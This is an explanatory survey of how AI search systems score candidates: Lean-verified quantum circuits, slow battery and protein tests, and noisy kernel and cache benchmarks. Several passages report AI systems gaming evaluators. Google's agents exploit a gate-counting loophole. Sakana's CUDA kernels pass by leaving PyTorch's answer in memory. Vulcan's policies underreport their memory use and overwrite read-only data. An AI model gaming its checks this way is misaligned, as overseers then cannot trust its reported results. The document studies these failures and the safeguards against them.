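A correctness statement in Google's library links a condition Θ on the state before the program to a condition Ψ on the state afterwards. A quantum state can satisfy a condition to any degree from 0 to 1, much like a probability. The statement is that, for every starting state,

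degree to which Θ holds before ≤ degree to which Ψ holds after

For a program that flips one qubit, if Ψ is "the qubit is 1", the matching Θ is "the qubit is 0". If a measurement before the flip would give 0 with probability 0.7, a measurement after it would give 1 with probability 0.7, so the two sides are equal. For a longer program, the proof works backwards from Ψ one step at a time. It can use general facts, such as what an adder does to any two numbers, so nobody has to write out the 2ⁿ numbers that describe a particular state.

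The library defines a correct subroutine in the same way. Starting from any input with its temporary qubits at 0, the program must return those qubits to 0 and satisfy every final condition at least as often as the intended operation would. Only a program that acts exactly like the intended operation can do this, so a single proof covers infinitely many states.

Google's specifications also permit error, but the limit applies to every case they cover. In the 5,616-qubit simulation, a circuit may deviate from the molecule's true evolution by at most 0.01, whatever the initial state. The limit does not depend on samples, so a circuit cannot pass by luck.

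### Results and baselines

Shirobokov and colleagues scored circuits for three scientific simulations by multiplying the number of qubits by the number of T gates. The table combines these scores with qubit counts from 凤凰网's *谷歌Gemini 4智能体优化量子算法* (2026), a news report on Google's announcement.

| Simulation | Baseline | New circuit | Cost reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| How fusion fuel slows a fast particle | 5,650 qubits | 4,338 qubits | 11.8-fold |
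| Light-driven reaction of a molecule with 47 nuclei and 187 electrons | cost 4.98 × 10¹⁵ | cost 6.06 × 10¹⁴ | 8.22-fold |
| Energy levels of cytochrome P450, an enzyme that breaks down medicines | cost 1.09 × 10¹², 481 qubits | cost 4.37 × 10¹¹, 333 qubits | 2.49-fold |

For the enzyme, dividing cost by qubits gives about 2.27 billion T gates before and 1.31 billion after, a reduction by a factor of 1.73. The number of qubits fell by a factor of 1.44, so the cost fell by a factor of 2.49.

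The size of these factors depends on the baseline. The best published figure for the enzyme was 2.26 × 10¹², more than five times that of the new circuit. Before comparing the two, Shirobokov and colleagues updated the old circuit with recent improvements, which roughly halved its figure, and adjusted it to their slightly broader task. They also used an updated baseline for the light-driven reaction.

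Some of the changes are easy to follow. In the light-driven reaction, a nucleus with a charge of 6 attracts an electron exactly as six unit charges at the same point would. The old circuit prepared a superposition with unequal weights for the different nuclei. The new one gives every unit charge the same weight and assigns six of them to that nucleus, which takes fewer operations. For the enzyme, the agents replaced a memory lookup that took many operations with a different way of encoding which term of the calculation to apply. Earlier researchers had found this encoding slightly worse than the baseline because it needed more qubits, and had suggested mixing it with the old one, as the agents' circuit does.

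The largest reduction, 290-fold, was for a routine that computes the arcsine, which many quantum algorithms use to load numbers into a quantum state. A classical computer can simulate this routine, so the agents could use numerical tests to guide the search before writing a proof.

Google's work on parallel search is scored differently, by the expected number of rounds of queries. Grover's algorithm looks for marked items in an unsorted collection by querying an *oracle*, a subroutine that recognizes them, and the parallel version makes several queries in each round. Shirobokov and colleagues reduced the expected number of rounds by a factor of up to 2.57. Measuring the number of rounds would give a noisy score because it varies from run to run, whereas a proof bounds the average directly.

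### What the proofs require

Before any search could start, Shirobokov and colleagues had to define quantum programs, states and costs in Lean. They built on Lean's existing libraries for mathematics and quantum information but wrote the rules for reasoning about programs from scratch, because existing tools assume that any collection of conditions has a weakest condition that implies them all and a strongest one that they all imply. Even two quantum conditions may lack these.

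Every candidate then needs its own proof. Shirobokov and colleagues do not estimate how much work this takes, but another Google project indicates how large such proofs can become. *Formal Verification of Signal's Protocol with Gemini* (Kohli and Chaudhuri, 2026) reports that AI agents wrote over three million lines of Lean to verify the core cryptographic protections of the messaging app Signal. Until recently, most research groups could not have done that much work for one piece of software, but it can be part of a search when agents write the proofs.

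Because the evaluator requires a proof, it also rejects correct circuits that the agents cannot prove correct. The requirement keeps incorrect circuits out of the results but narrows the search, and a sound idea may lose to a worse one that is easier to prove.

A proof lets other agents build on a circuit without reviewing it. Google's teams shared verified circuits on a wiki and discussed unproved ideas at "conferences". Once both the wiki and the conferences were running, ideas from other teams accounted for 39% of the cost reduction, averaged over the three simulations. In the light-driven reaction, the lead changed teams eight times, and the biggest single drop in cost, 34%, began as one team's conference proposal that another team refined and proved. Failed ideas were useful too, because a proof that a certain shortcut could not work stopped two proposals from other teams.

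### Errors in the specification and the cost model

Lean confirms that a circuit meets the specification, but people have to decide whether the specification describes what they want. In the score equation, the proof eliminates e and limits b(x) to mistakes in the specification, including its rules for counting operations. *QEDIA* (2026), another system for verifying quantum programs in Lean, divides the work in the same way. AI agents wrote its proofs, Lean checked them, and the human authors took responsibility for the specifications.

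Some candidates from Google's agents had broken proofs or inaccurate cost estimates, which the external verifier and criticism from other teams caught. Others exploited a loophole in how a specification counted Toffoli gates, which lowered the score without improving the circuit. A verifier cannot catch this because the proof is valid, so researchers and agent teams had to notice the problem and revise the specification.

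A specification could have such a loophole if it counted a T gate and a Toffoli gate as one operation each, although a Toffoli gate takes several T gates to build. Replacing two T gates with one Toffoli gate, wherever possible, would then lower the score but increase the number of T gates needed to build the real circuit.

In *Automating quantum circuit optimization with AI agents*, Crichigno and Flammia (2026) treat building the evaluator as part of the research. They validated and froze the evaluator for each challenge before any agent submitted a solution. Freezing keeps the scores comparable but preserves any loophole the validation missed.

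Even without a loophole, the cost formula is only a proxy for how hard the circuit is to run on a real machine. Google multiplies qubits by T gates, which gives the two equal weight, and a different weighting can reverse a ranking. For example, a circuit with 1,000 qubits and 1 million T gates beats one with 500 qubits and 3 million T gates, because its product is lower, at 1 billion against 1.5 billion. If the formula squares the number of qubits, the 500-qubit circuit wins, at 750 billion against 1 trillion.

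Shirobokov and colleagues expect qubits to be scarcer than gates on early machines, which favours giving qubits more weight. On hardware that can run many T gates at once, the number of successive layers of T gates may matter more than the total number of T gates. Their formula also leaves out error correction and the work of moving qubits. *Agentic AI for Discovering Fault-Tolerant Quantum Circuits* (2026) notes that two related searches for circuits with low Toffoli and qubit counts leave fault tolerance, the ability to withstand hardware errors, to later work. The paper's own evaluator scores fault tolerance directly.

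A specification can also be too strict. Google's specification for the light-driven reaction requires a circuit to work on every input state, to match the baseline. This includes states that break the symmetry rules for identical particles and so never occur in nature. A circuit that used fewer operations but failed only on those states would be just as useful to a chemist, but the evaluator would reject it. The specification for the enzyme fixes the mathematical form in which the circuit receives the molecule's energy terms, so the agents were not allowed to look for a better form, although much of the recent progress on such simulations came from finding one.

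## Batteries, networks and proteins: scores that take hours or days

Scoring a method of charging a battery requires charging a real cell many times or running a detailed simulation of one, because the battery's lifetime depends on chemical wear. A matrix multiplication scheme is easier to score, since a program only has to examine its coefficients. Computer networks and optical parts, like batteries, have to be tested or simulated, and a search in these fields may get only a few dozen scores in total.

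In *Janus*, Liu, Wang and colleagues compared the time per evaluation for two of AlphaEvolve's mathematical problems and three engineering problems. The last column of the table shows how many evaluations fit in 24 hours if they run one after another.

| Problem | One evaluation | Time | Evaluations per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplying 4×4 matrices | rebuild the target tensor and count the multiplications | about 0.7 ms | about 123 million |
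| Kissing number in 11 dimensions | check every pair of 593 points | about 0.62 s | about 139,000 |
| A tiny cavity that traps light | simulate the light in three dimensions | about 10 hours | 2.4 |
| Congestion control in a data centre | simulate 5 seconds of traffic among 6,144 computers | 11 to 27 hours | 0.9 to 2.2 |
| Fast charging of a battery | charge and discharge a physical cell 100 times | about 4 days | 0.25 |

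One battery test takes as long as nearly 500 million checks of a matrix scheme.

The network simulation is slow because the simulator, ns-3, follows individual packets of data. It takes roughly 8,000 to 19,000 times as long as the traffic itself would. The 6,144-computer network comes from *Scalable Tail Latency Estimation for Data Center Networks* (2022), which introduced a faster way to estimate the delays of the slowest transfers. To check the estimates against ns-3 in nearly 200 other scenarios, the researchers shrank the network to 256 computers. At full size, 200 simulations run one after another would have taken three to seven months.

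The goal of the battery problem is a cell that lasts as many cycles as possible. Each test cycle takes just under an hour, so a cell that lasts 1,000 cycles would take about 40 days to wear out. The 100-cycle test uses early wear to predict lifetime, so even its four-day score is a proxy for how long the cell will last.

### Older limits on evaluation time

FunSearch, AlphaEvolve's predecessor at Google DeepMind, could not have handled any of the three engineering problems. It paired a language model with a programmed evaluator and beat the best known results on several problems, as Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues (2023) report in *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*. According to Novikov and colleagues, FunSearch needed each score within 20 minutes on one processor and used millions of samples from the language model. *The Little Scientist*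 (2026) gives figures of 2 million programs and $800 to $1,400 of cloud computing for a single FunSearch result. If each program had used the full 20 minutes, scoring them all would have taken 76 years of processor time.

AlphaEvolve could use evaluations that ran for hours on many specialized chips, mainly because it needed only thousands of samples. If each candidate takes 100 hours of computing, a hundred machines would need about six weeks to score a thousand candidates and more than 200 years to score two million.

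Google Cloud's *AlphaEvolve API reference* limits a run of the version Google now sells to 100,000 candidates, 30 at a time, over at most seven days. A run can reach 100,000 only if each candidate takes no more than about three minutes on average, including the time to write it. If scoring a candidate takes ten hours, a run can complete at most 480 candidates, and if it takes four days, only 30.

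When each score takes hours or days, it makes sense to put more effort into each candidate before scoring it. Ishibashi, Yano and Oyamada (2026), in *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents*, tested a search on a circle-packing problem while holding the total amount of language-model text fixed. The search did better when it wrote fewer candidates and reasoned longer about each. Circle packings are quick to score, so the case for careful candidates should be stronger when scoring is slow.

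### What more machines change

A laboratory that can test 100 cells at once can score 100 charging schedules in four days. But a search uses the scores from earlier rounds to build new candidates, so the rounds must run one after another. At four days each, the laboratory can run about 91 rounds a year, and testing more cells at once doesn't increase that number.

Novikov and colleagues describe the same limit for AlphaEvolve, where slow evaluations reduce the number of successive changes a search can make unless each evaluation can be split into parts that run in parallel. A test that repeats a program from many random starts is easy to split, but a battery test is not, because the hundredth charge must come after the first 99 have worn the battery.

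Extra machines don't reduce the total computation either. The light simulation occupies 16 processor cores for ten hours, so 1,000 candidates take 160,000 core-hours whether they run one at a time or in parallel. A parallel search may even need more candidates, because it chooses new ones before the scores of those still running are available. Georgiev and colleagues measured this trade-off between speed and total work on a problem with a fast score, using between 2 and 20 parallel threads. With 20 threads, AlphaEvolve beat the published bound much sooner but made more calls to the language model in total.

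Running tests in parallel complicates the advice to use few, careful candidates. *The Little Scientist* describes a system that tests one hypothesis at a time and reached a top-ranked result with 2,100 calls to a language model, but it concedes that a parallel search may still be better when evaluation is expensive. Suppose a careful search needs 50 battery tests in sequence, while a cruder one needs 500 tests in five rounds of 100. The careful search takes 200 days, while the cruder one takes 20 but uses ten times as many cells.

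### A fast proxy in place of the slow score

Fitting a statistical model to a few slow scores and searching with its predictions can save time, but the search may then select solutions that do badly when measured. Liu and colleagues show this using existing laboratory measurements of green fluorescent protein. They trained a model on variants close to the natural protein and used it to guide a search over a much wider range. As the search moved away from the training data, the model's predicted scores rose to about 5.6 while the measured fluorescence of the selected variants fell to about 2.9.

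In the score equation, b(x) had grown to about 2.7. The search favoured variants that the proxy overrated, which were easiest to find where the proxy had no data.

Refitting the proxy as new measurements arrive helps only partly, because the measurements are few and mostly cover candidates that the search already favoured. Physical systems can also change behaviour abruptly, and a model fitted to a dozen results can easily miss the change. For example, when several computers send data to one receiver, the network loses almost no data until the load exceeds its capacity, and then losses jump.

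A language model can supply some of the missing knowledge. Liu and colleagues asked one to write a formula for these losses, then compared the formula with five standard statistical models that had the same 12 simulations to learn from. Each had to find the number of senders at which losses first reach 0.5%, in eight network settings that were not in those simulations. On average, the formula missed by half a step on the list of sender counts tested, while the best standard model missed by more than two steps.

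A fast test can also be a real test instead of a prediction. AlphaEvolve can run a series of tests of increasing difficulty and drop a candidate as soon as it does badly. If a ten-minute test eliminates 90 of 100 candidates before a ten-hour one, total testing time falls from 1,000 hours to about 117. This helps only if the candidates that would do well on the long test also do well on the short one.

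### Using proxies only to choose what to test

Liu and colleagues built Janus, a system that searches for proxies as well as solutions. It never uses the proxies to determine what counts as a success.

1. A language model writes new candidates by changing ones that have already passed the slow evaluator.
2. A small group of proxies, also written by the language model, predicts how good each new candidate is and how likely it is to be valid.
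3. Janus ranks the waiting candidates and sends one to the slow evaluator.
4. Janus discards the prediction. The candidate becomes a parent for later ones only if the slow evaluator finds it valid.
5. The new result changes how much weight each proxy gets. From time to time the language model writes new proxies, and Janus fits them to the results so far.

The ranking in the third step uses the formula

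priority = w₁ · p · s + w₂ · p · u + w₃ · n

Here p is the predicted probability that the candidate is valid, s is its predicted quality, u is the uncertainty of that quality prediction, and n is how much its code differs from earlier candidates. The weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ are fixed. A candidate can therefore be tested because it looks good, because the proxies disagree about it, or because it is unusual.

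Janus evaluates proxies mainly by whether the few candidates they rank highest include the best ones found so far. Large errors on poor candidates do little harm as long as the proxy still ranks those candidates low.

A proxy that overrates a bad candidate can waste a slow evaluation, but it cannot put that candidate among the results. Underrating is harder to notice, because a good candidate that every proxy underrates may never be tested. Janus therefore sometimes sends a candidate to the slow evaluator without ranking it first.

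Liu and colleagues compared Janus with the same kind of search without proxies. They counted the slow evaluations each needed to reach 99% of the improvement that the search without proxies eventually achieved.

| Task | Evaluator used in the test | Without proxies | Janus | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charging a battery | simulated cell, 30 cycles at each of three temperatures | 82 | 32 | 61% |
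| Managing a network queue | six 8-second simulations of one bottleneck | 222 | 100 | 55% |
| Separating two wavelengths of light | two-dimensional simulation | 48 | 40 | 17% |
| Controlling a chemical reactor | equations solved for three scenarios | 15 | 3 | 80% |
| Restocking perishable goods | 36 simulated periods of 180 days | 29 | 5 | 83% |

The average reduction, with each task weighted equally, is 59.1%. The two largest reductions come from tasks where the search without proxies needed fewer than 30 evaluations. Liu and colleagues ran each method only three times per task, so a few lucky candidates could change those two percentages considerably. Across all five tasks, the total number of evaluations fell from 396 to 180, a reduction of 55%.

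The evaluators in these tests are also much faster to run than the ones in the first table. The battery is simulated, and a formula extrapolates its lifetime from early wear. The network has one bottleneck instead of 6,144 computers, and the light moves in two dimensions instead of three. If the battery result carried over to physical cells, 82 tests in sequence would take 328 days and 32 would take 128 days. Liu and colleagues did not test whether it does, and a physical cell would add noise that their simulation lacks.

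The comparisons show that a search can do worse with a poor proxy than with none. A search guided by a standard statistical model, which predicted scores from the similarity of candidates' code, did worse than the search without proxies on four of the five tasks. Janus lost about a third of its final improvement on the light-separating task when it had to keep its original proxies throughout. On the battery task with a weaker language model, Janus was behind the search without proxies for much of the run and overtook it only towards the end.

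Janus also used 1.8 to 4.5 times as much language-model text per slow evaluation. The extra text is worth generating when an evaluation takes ten hours, but not when it takes a millisecond.

### Slow and exact, or slow and noisy

A slow evaluator can still be exact, as a full check of the 55-dimensional kissing arrangement would be. The light simulation also has no noise, so one run per design is enough. Its results may still differ systematically from the behavior of a manufactured cavity, which has small flaws that the simulation leaves out.

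Laboratory measurements are usually both slow and noisy. Two cells from the same batch wear out at different rates, even on the same charging schedule. Suppose the lifetimes of such cells have a standard deviation of 100 cycles, and a new schedule really adds 50 cycles to the average. If a laboratory tests n cells on each schedule, the difference between the two averages has a standard deviation of

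100 · √(2/n)

For the 50-cycle gain to be twice that size, n has to be 32, so the comparison takes 64 cells, whereas an exact evaluator would need only two tests. Choosing the best of many schedules would take even more tests, because the winner's score would be inflated.

Extra equipment helps more with noise than with slowness. Repeated tests do not depend on one another's results, so a laboratory with room for 64 cells can run the whole comparison in four days.

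Researchers can also fix the random seeds in a simulation, as in the network evaluator used in the Janus tests, but they can't do this with a physical battery.

### Designed proteins in the laboratory

OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* announced a laboratory test of this kind in November 2026. The task was to design very small proteins that attach to a chosen spot on a larger one. *OpenAI Says GPT-6 Can Design Proteins* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 proposed the three-dimensional shapes, a specialized model chose a sequence of amino acids for each shape, and two other specialized models filtered the candidates. OpenAI's partner Onava then made 322 of the proteins and measured whether they bound to their targets.

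Of the 322 designs, 35 (10.9%) showed evidence of binding. All 322 had passed the computer filters, so about nine in ten designs that passed showed no evidence of binding. The filters may still have been useful, since a random selection might have done far worse. But the rejected designs were never tested in the laboratory, so the results can't show how many good ones the filters discarded. Testing a random sample of the rejects would give an estimate, much as the unranked candidates do in Janus.

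Of the 35 hits across the five targets, 18 were for the protein IL-17A and only one was for TrkA. Counts this small are sensitive to measurement error. If the test wrongly reported binding for 1% of the designs that don't bind, about three of the 35 hits would be false, and the single TrkA hit could be one of them. Repeating the measurement for only the 35 apparent hits would expose most such errors and require about a ninth as many tests as the first round.

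凤凰网科技's *OpenAI发布GPT-6蛋白质设计预印本* (2026) compares the 10.9% with the 19% reported in the original paper on RFdiffusion, a specialized design model. The two figures come from separate campaigns, and both depend on the filters and targets as well as the model. On a computer benchmark that scores protein shapes, GPT-6.2 scored slightly below RFdiffusion. A newer internal OpenAI model scored above RFdiffusion, with 43.7% of its designs meeting the criteria against 27.8%, but only a laboratory test could show whether its proteins bind more often. OpenAI had warned in *Accelerating life sciences research with Retro Biosciences* that computer evaluations of protein models are "often of limited value" as a guide to real use.

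Success was much more common when the model started from a molecule that already worked. When GPT-6 redesigned parts of existing antibodies and related fragments, 128 of 182 variants (70%) bound to one target and 179 of 272 (66%) bound to another.

Binding is in turn a proxy for what a drug developer wants. Faisal notes that OpenAI published no figures for the proteins' binding strength, potency or toxicity. Weak and strong binders both count as hits, so a search that maximized the number of hits would not favor the strong ones.

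## Faster software: scores read from a clock or a simulator

Timing a program is much quicker than testing a battery, but the times also vary slightly between runs, even with the same input on the same machine. Counting instructions avoids this variation, as counting gates does for quantum circuits. But users want fast software, and a program with fewer instructions is sometimes slower.

### Counting instructions and timing them

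AlphaDev, a Google DeepMind system, used both scores. In *Faster sorting algorithms discovered using deep reinforcement learning*, Mankowitz, Michi and colleagues (2023) trained it to write small sorting routines directly in processor instructions. Sorting libraries split long lists into pieces of a few numbers each, so they call these routines constantly.

The test for correctness can be complete. Three numbers can come in only 13 orders, counting ties, and the evaluator tries them all. Six numbers can come in 4,683 orders, but Mankowitz and colleagues proved that testing 64 lists of zeros and ones is enough. AlphaDev's routine for sorting three numbers had 17 instructions, against 18 for the best human version, and its routine for five had 42 against 46. For four numbers, it matched the human count of 28.

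The count predicts running time well when the program has no *branches*, which are points where it jumps to different instructions depending on the data. Mankowitz and colleagues timed correct programs of various lengths. For routines without branches, the correlation between program length and running time was between 0.98 and 1.00. Routines that accept lists of different sizes need branches, and their correlation was 0.65 for lists of up to three numbers, −0.02 for up to four, and −0.68 for up to five, where shorter programs tended to be slower.

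Even without branches, a shorter program is not always faster. Neri (2023), in *Shorter and faster than Sort3AlphaDev*, timed AlphaDev's 17-instruction routine against straightforward code that recent compilers turn into 18 instructions, and the 18-instruction version was faster. The longer program was also faster in two of AlphaDev's own comparisons.

| Task | Shorter program | Longer program | Advantage of the longer program |
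|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting three numbers | 17 instructions (AlphaDev) | 18 instructions (Neri) | 1.06 to 1.29 times as fast |
| A programming-contest problem | 13 instructions (human) | 29 instructions (AlphaDev) | 1.13 times as fast |
| Sorting five numbers | 42 instructions (AlphaDev) | 43 instructions (AlphaDev) | more efficient when rewritten in C++ |

Instructions differ in how long they take. In the contest problem, AlphaDev replaced slow multiplications with a larger number of additions and subtractions. A processor can also work on several instructions at once if they don't depend on one another. Suppose it can start two per clock cycle and each takes one cycle. Four independent instructions then take two cycles, but three instructions take three cycles if each needs the result of the one before. Codish, Cruz-Filipe and colleagues (2015) had already seen this effect in *Applying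 Sorting Networks to Synthesize Optimized Sorting Libraries*. Judging by the number of comparisons and swaps, their code should have had no real advantage, but it ran significantly faster because it used this parallelism and avoided branches.

The length of a program can also differ from the number of instructions it executes. Neri wrote a 14-instruction routine for three numbers that contains a loop. It executes 10 instructions if no number is larger than the third, and 20 otherwise. Mankowitz and colleagues had reported from an exhaustive search that no routine for three numbers could have fewer than 17 instructions. Neri also found one with 15 instructions and no loop. The exhaustive search may have missed it because AlphaDev worked with a restricted set of instructions.

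Mankowitz and colleagues scored routines with branches by running time. Timing every program would have taken too long, so they trained AlphaDev to predict running times and measured fewer than 0.002% of the programs it generated.

### Why the same program takes different times

A processor keeps recently used data in *caches*, small memories that are much faster than the main one, so a run finishes sooner when its data is already there. Other programs compete for the same caches and can interrupt the run. The processor's clock speed changes with temperature and load. The first run is often the slowest because the machine is still loading code and data, so testers usually discard a few warm-up runs.

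Most of these disturbances slow a program down, so a few very slow runs can distort the mean. For example, if program A takes 100, 101, 100, 102 and 101 milliseconds in five runs, and program B takes 96, 97, 96, 97 and 141 because something interrupted its last run, then B has a worse mean than A (105.4 against 100.8) but a better median (97 against 101). More runs make the median steadier, and it stays useful as long as fewer than half of the runs have a large delay.

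Mankowitz and colleagues measured each program 1,000 times, each time on 10,000 random lists. They spread the measurements across ten machines during training and 100 machines for the final comparison. They counted clock cycles instead of seconds, which reduces the effect of a changing clock speed. They used the fifth percentile as the score, roughly the 50th fastest of the 1,000 measurements, assuming that most noise only adds time. AlphaDev's routine for sorting lists of up to three numbers was 3.9% faster than the human one, with a margin of error of about 0.2% on its time.

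The median and the fifth percentile both ignore the slowest runs. This is right if the machine made those runs slow but wrong if the program did. A program that postponed some of its work and did it all on every hundredth run would look fast by either measure.

Repeating a measurement also leaves systematic errors in place. When Mankowitz and colleagues compared the C++ library's sorting function before and after adding AlphaDev's routines, they included lists with a single number, which need no sorting, so the function simply returns. On one ARM processor, the new version took 3.95% longer on these lists, although repeated runs of each version agreed to within half a percent. A difference that persists across runs behaves like b in the score equation, although Mankowitz and colleagues call it noise.

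The test program takes time too. In one of Neri's runs, AlphaDev's routine took 272,347 nanoseconds and Neri's took 260,922, but 75,740 of each went on reading the test cases. Neri subtracted this overhead before comparing them:

(272,347 − 75,740) / (260,922 − 75,740) = 1.06

On another machine, the ratio was 1.07 with one compiler and 1.25 with a different one. Speed therefore depends on the compiler and processor as well as the program, and a search needs to time candidates on the setup where users will run them.

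### Sakana AI's CUDA Engineer

Neural networks do most of their computing in *kernels*, small programs that run on a graphics processor. In February 2025 Sakana AI announced the AI CUDA Engineer, which uses language models to write kernels in CUDA, Nvidia's platform for programming its chips. The system searched for faster versions of 250 operations in PyTorch, a standard library for neural networks. Its evaluator checked each kernel's output against PyTorch's and timed the kernel on an Nvidia H100.

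Sakana AI claimed speedups of 10 to 100 times in its announcement (*Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains*, 2025), but the typical speedups in its paper were much smaller. *The AI CUDA Engineer* (Lange, Prasad and colleagues, 2025) reported kernels at least as fast as PyTorch's for 186 of the 250 operations, with a median speedup of 1.52 among those 186 and 1.34 overall. It reported speedups of 50 or more for a few operations.

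A speedup that large can be real if the baseline is wasteful. Multiplying by a diagonal matrix, one of the operations in question, only requires scaling each row of the other matrix, so a kernel that does just this can be far faster than a program that carries out the full multiplication.

But outsiders who tested the kernels could not reproduce the claimed speedups. The newsletter Import AI (2025) credits a Twitter user with finding a flaw in how the evaluation code handled memory. The flaw let the system avoid the correctness check in a number of cases. The Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1* describes a similar flaw. The evaluator computes the right answer with PyTorch, then reads the kernel's output from the same memory. If the kernel does nothing, the right answer is still there and the kernel passes.

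Such a kernel also finishes almost immediately, so a search for speed will rank it above every candidate that does the computation. Timing it a thousand times would make the measurement more precise but would not correct the ranking.

Sakana AI acknowledged the flaw within days of the announcement. Its chief executive, David Ha, said preliminary results suggested improvements "closer to the 10% to 100% level", according to a Nikkei Asia report summarized in Techmeme's *Sakana CEO David Ha says its AI CUDA Engineer "cheated" to speed*. Improvements of that size are speedups of 1.1 to 2 times.

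In September, Lange, Sun and colleagues (2025) published fuller results in *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization*. They ran a new version of the search on 200 of the original tasks. The average speedup was 3.13x, but it fell to 1.49x when they excluded tasks with known loopholes. Some kernels had shown false speedups of 50x to 120x. On the full set, the search also appeared to beat the model described in *Kevin* (2025), a model trained to write kernels, but Lange and colleagues attribute the high speedups largely to the loopholes.

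### Better tests for kernels

Lange and colleagues built a stricter benchmark, robust-kbench. A kernel's results must agree with PyTorch's to within 0.00001, and the benchmark varies the inputs and the network's starting values so that a kernel can't rely on one case. It estimates running time in several ways to check that the estimates agree. The best kernels were up to 2.5 times as fast as PyTorch's when running a network, but gains were smaller for the calculations that adjust a network during training.

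A kernel may run in milliseconds, but compiling it takes at least a minute. Lange and colleagues therefore had language models check for errors first. In each round, the system wrote eight kernels and tested only the four that the models rated most likely to be correct. The models' predictions were correct about 73% to 82% of the time, depending on the type of error. As in Janus, the system used these predictions only to choose which kernels to test, and the hardware test determined which ones passed.

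The original tasks came from KernelBench, a Stanford benchmark, and some had flaws that no correctness test could fix. One asked for the average of a *softmax*, an operation that turns n numbers into n positive shares adding up to 1. That average is always 1/n, so a kernel can return the right answer without reading its input. The evaluator then records a huge speedup for a kernel that is useless to anyone who needs a fast softmax.

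Other tasks were too short to time properly. Starting a kernel takes a small fixed time, which can make up most of the measured time when a task finishes in microseconds. The Stanford lab found dozens of such tasks. One took 13 microseconds in total. If starting the kernel took 10 of them, a kernel that did the remaining work three times as fast would appear only 1.18 times as fast. The lab resized its simpler tasks to take between 1 and 15 milliseconds.

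The Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab also suggests comparing each result with what the hardware can do. Multiplying two 4096×4096 matrices takes about 137 billion operations, and an H100 can perform at most about 990 trillion per second on the type of numbers used, so a kernel that performs them all needs at least 0.138 milliseconds. This check exposes the most extreme cheats, but a kernel that falsely appears 1.5 times as fast as a slow baseline may still take longer than this minimum. The lab warns that new exploits keep appearing after it fixes old ones, and recommends that someone read the code of any kernel with a high score.

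### A simulator without noise

A simulator can remove timing noise altogether. *Vulcan* (Dwivedula, Campbell and colleagues, 2025), a project on generating rules for managing computer systems, shows that a search can still game a simulator. The researchers had the language model Claude Opus 4.5 write eviction policies, which decide what to remove from a full cache to make room for something new. The simulator replayed ten recorded sequences of requests and counted how often the requested object was missing from the cache. A policy gets the same count each time it is run on the same requests, unless it makes random choices.

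A policy needs its own memory for each object, for example to record when a program last used the object. The simulator relied on the amount that each policy reported. After fifty rounds of search, Dwivedula and colleagues inspected the policies and found that they had underreported their memory use. Some policies, including the best one, reported 16 bytes per object but used up to 40. All fifty policies had this fault according to the paper's appendix, but the main text says "several".

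Suppose a cache holds 1,000,000 bytes and each object is 100 bytes long. A policy that needs 40 extra bytes per object has room for 7,142 objects. If it reports only 16, the simulator allows 8,620 objects, 21% more, and the cache contains more of the requested objects even though the policy is no better at choosing what to keep. With 4,000-byte objects, the same false report adds only 0.6%. The size of b(x) therefore depends on the data as well as the policy.

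The policies appeared to improve on a simple rule, removing the oldest object first, by 3% to 5.1%. Dwivedula and colleagues say the false reports produced part of this gain. After they corrected the reports by hand, the best policy improved on the rule by 1.2% to 13.66%. The corrected range extends higher than the inflated one, so the two probably come from different measurements, and the difference between them would not show how much the false reports contributed.

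Dwivedula and colleagues repeated the experiment with a coding agent that could explore the simulator's code. None of its ten policies used the memory loophole, but several overwrote data they were only supposed to read. One had a bug that could free the same memory twice, which went undetected because the evaluator never called the faulty function.

Vulcan addresses this by having the language model write only the formula that ranks objects, in a restricted programming language. Trusted code handles the memory, so a policy can't misreport how much it uses. But such limits can be too tight. When policies could only choose among eight objects preselected by a standard rule, the best one did hardly better than that rule alone. With Vulcan's looser limits, some policies designed for particular workloads had as few as half as many misses as the standard ones.

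### Google's safeguards

Google Cloud recommends several safeguards for AlphaEvolve, most of them against gaming.

| Safeguard | Noise or gaming | What it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Fix the random seeds | noise | scores that depend on which random numbers a program draws |
| Run each candidate twice on the same input and compare the outputs | both | candidates that rely on a lucky random result |
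| Test the winners on held-out data | gaming | candidates tuned to the test data |
| Reject code that uses certain functions, such as those that reach the operating system | gaming | candidates that tamper with their surroundings |
| Check that the code outside the marked parts is unchanged | gaming | candidates that rewrite the fixed part of the program |
| Check for evaluations that finish in microseconds | gaming | candidates with the answer already written in |
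| Keep the scoring code in a file the language model cannot see | gaming | exploits based on reading that code |
| Adjust the weights of partial scores and penalties | gaming | candidates that maximize one part of the score or accept a penalty |

The last safeguard matters when a candidate that breaks a rule loses points instead of being disqualified. If breaking a rule gains 10 points and the penalty is 5, the search will come to favor candidates that break it. Google Cloud advises raising the penalty substantially and, if that fails, stating in the prompt that such solutions are invalid whatever their score.

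None of these measures makes running times more consistent. A fixed seed controls a program's random numbers but not interruptions or the processor's temperature, and running a candidate twice compares only its outputs. Google Cloud's rule that a candidate must always get the same score is therefore hard to meet with measured times. Novikov and colleagues nevertheless used AlphaEvolve to speed up kernels at Google.

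The measures against gaming would also have missed some of the exploits above. Many legitimate kernels finish in microseconds, so a time limit has to depend on the task, as the Stanford lab's does. Vulcan's first policies misreported their memory use in code that they were supposed to include. They did so on every run, and held-out requests would not have exposed them because the simulator would still have relied on the reported figures. The simulator would have had to measure the memory itself.

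## Classifiers and training methods: scores that change from run to run

The same program may take 100 milliseconds in one run and 102 in the next. Training a neural network twice by the same method, however, produces two different networks, and one may really be better than the other. A search for better training methods therefore has to distinguish a better method from a lucky run, and each run can take hours on expensive chips.

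### Why two runs of one method differ

Training begins with random *weights*, the numbers inside a network that training adjusts. It then goes through the examples in random order and changes the weights a little after each batch. Runs with different seeds therefore start from different weights and go through the data in a different order.

Changing either the initial weights or the data order is enough to change the result. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) reports results from repeatedly training a language model with 300 million weights, scored by its *loss*, which measures how badly it predicts text. Over five runs, the standard deviation of the loss was 0.0076 when only the initial weights changed, 0.0072 when only the data order changed, and 0.0082 when both did. The last figure would be about 0.0105, or √(0.0076² + 0.0072²), if the two effects were independent and additive.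 Five runs give only a rough estimate, but *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) describes a similar pattern in image classifiers. A small disturbance early in training grows until the network makes noticeably different predictions, so a further disturbance adds little.

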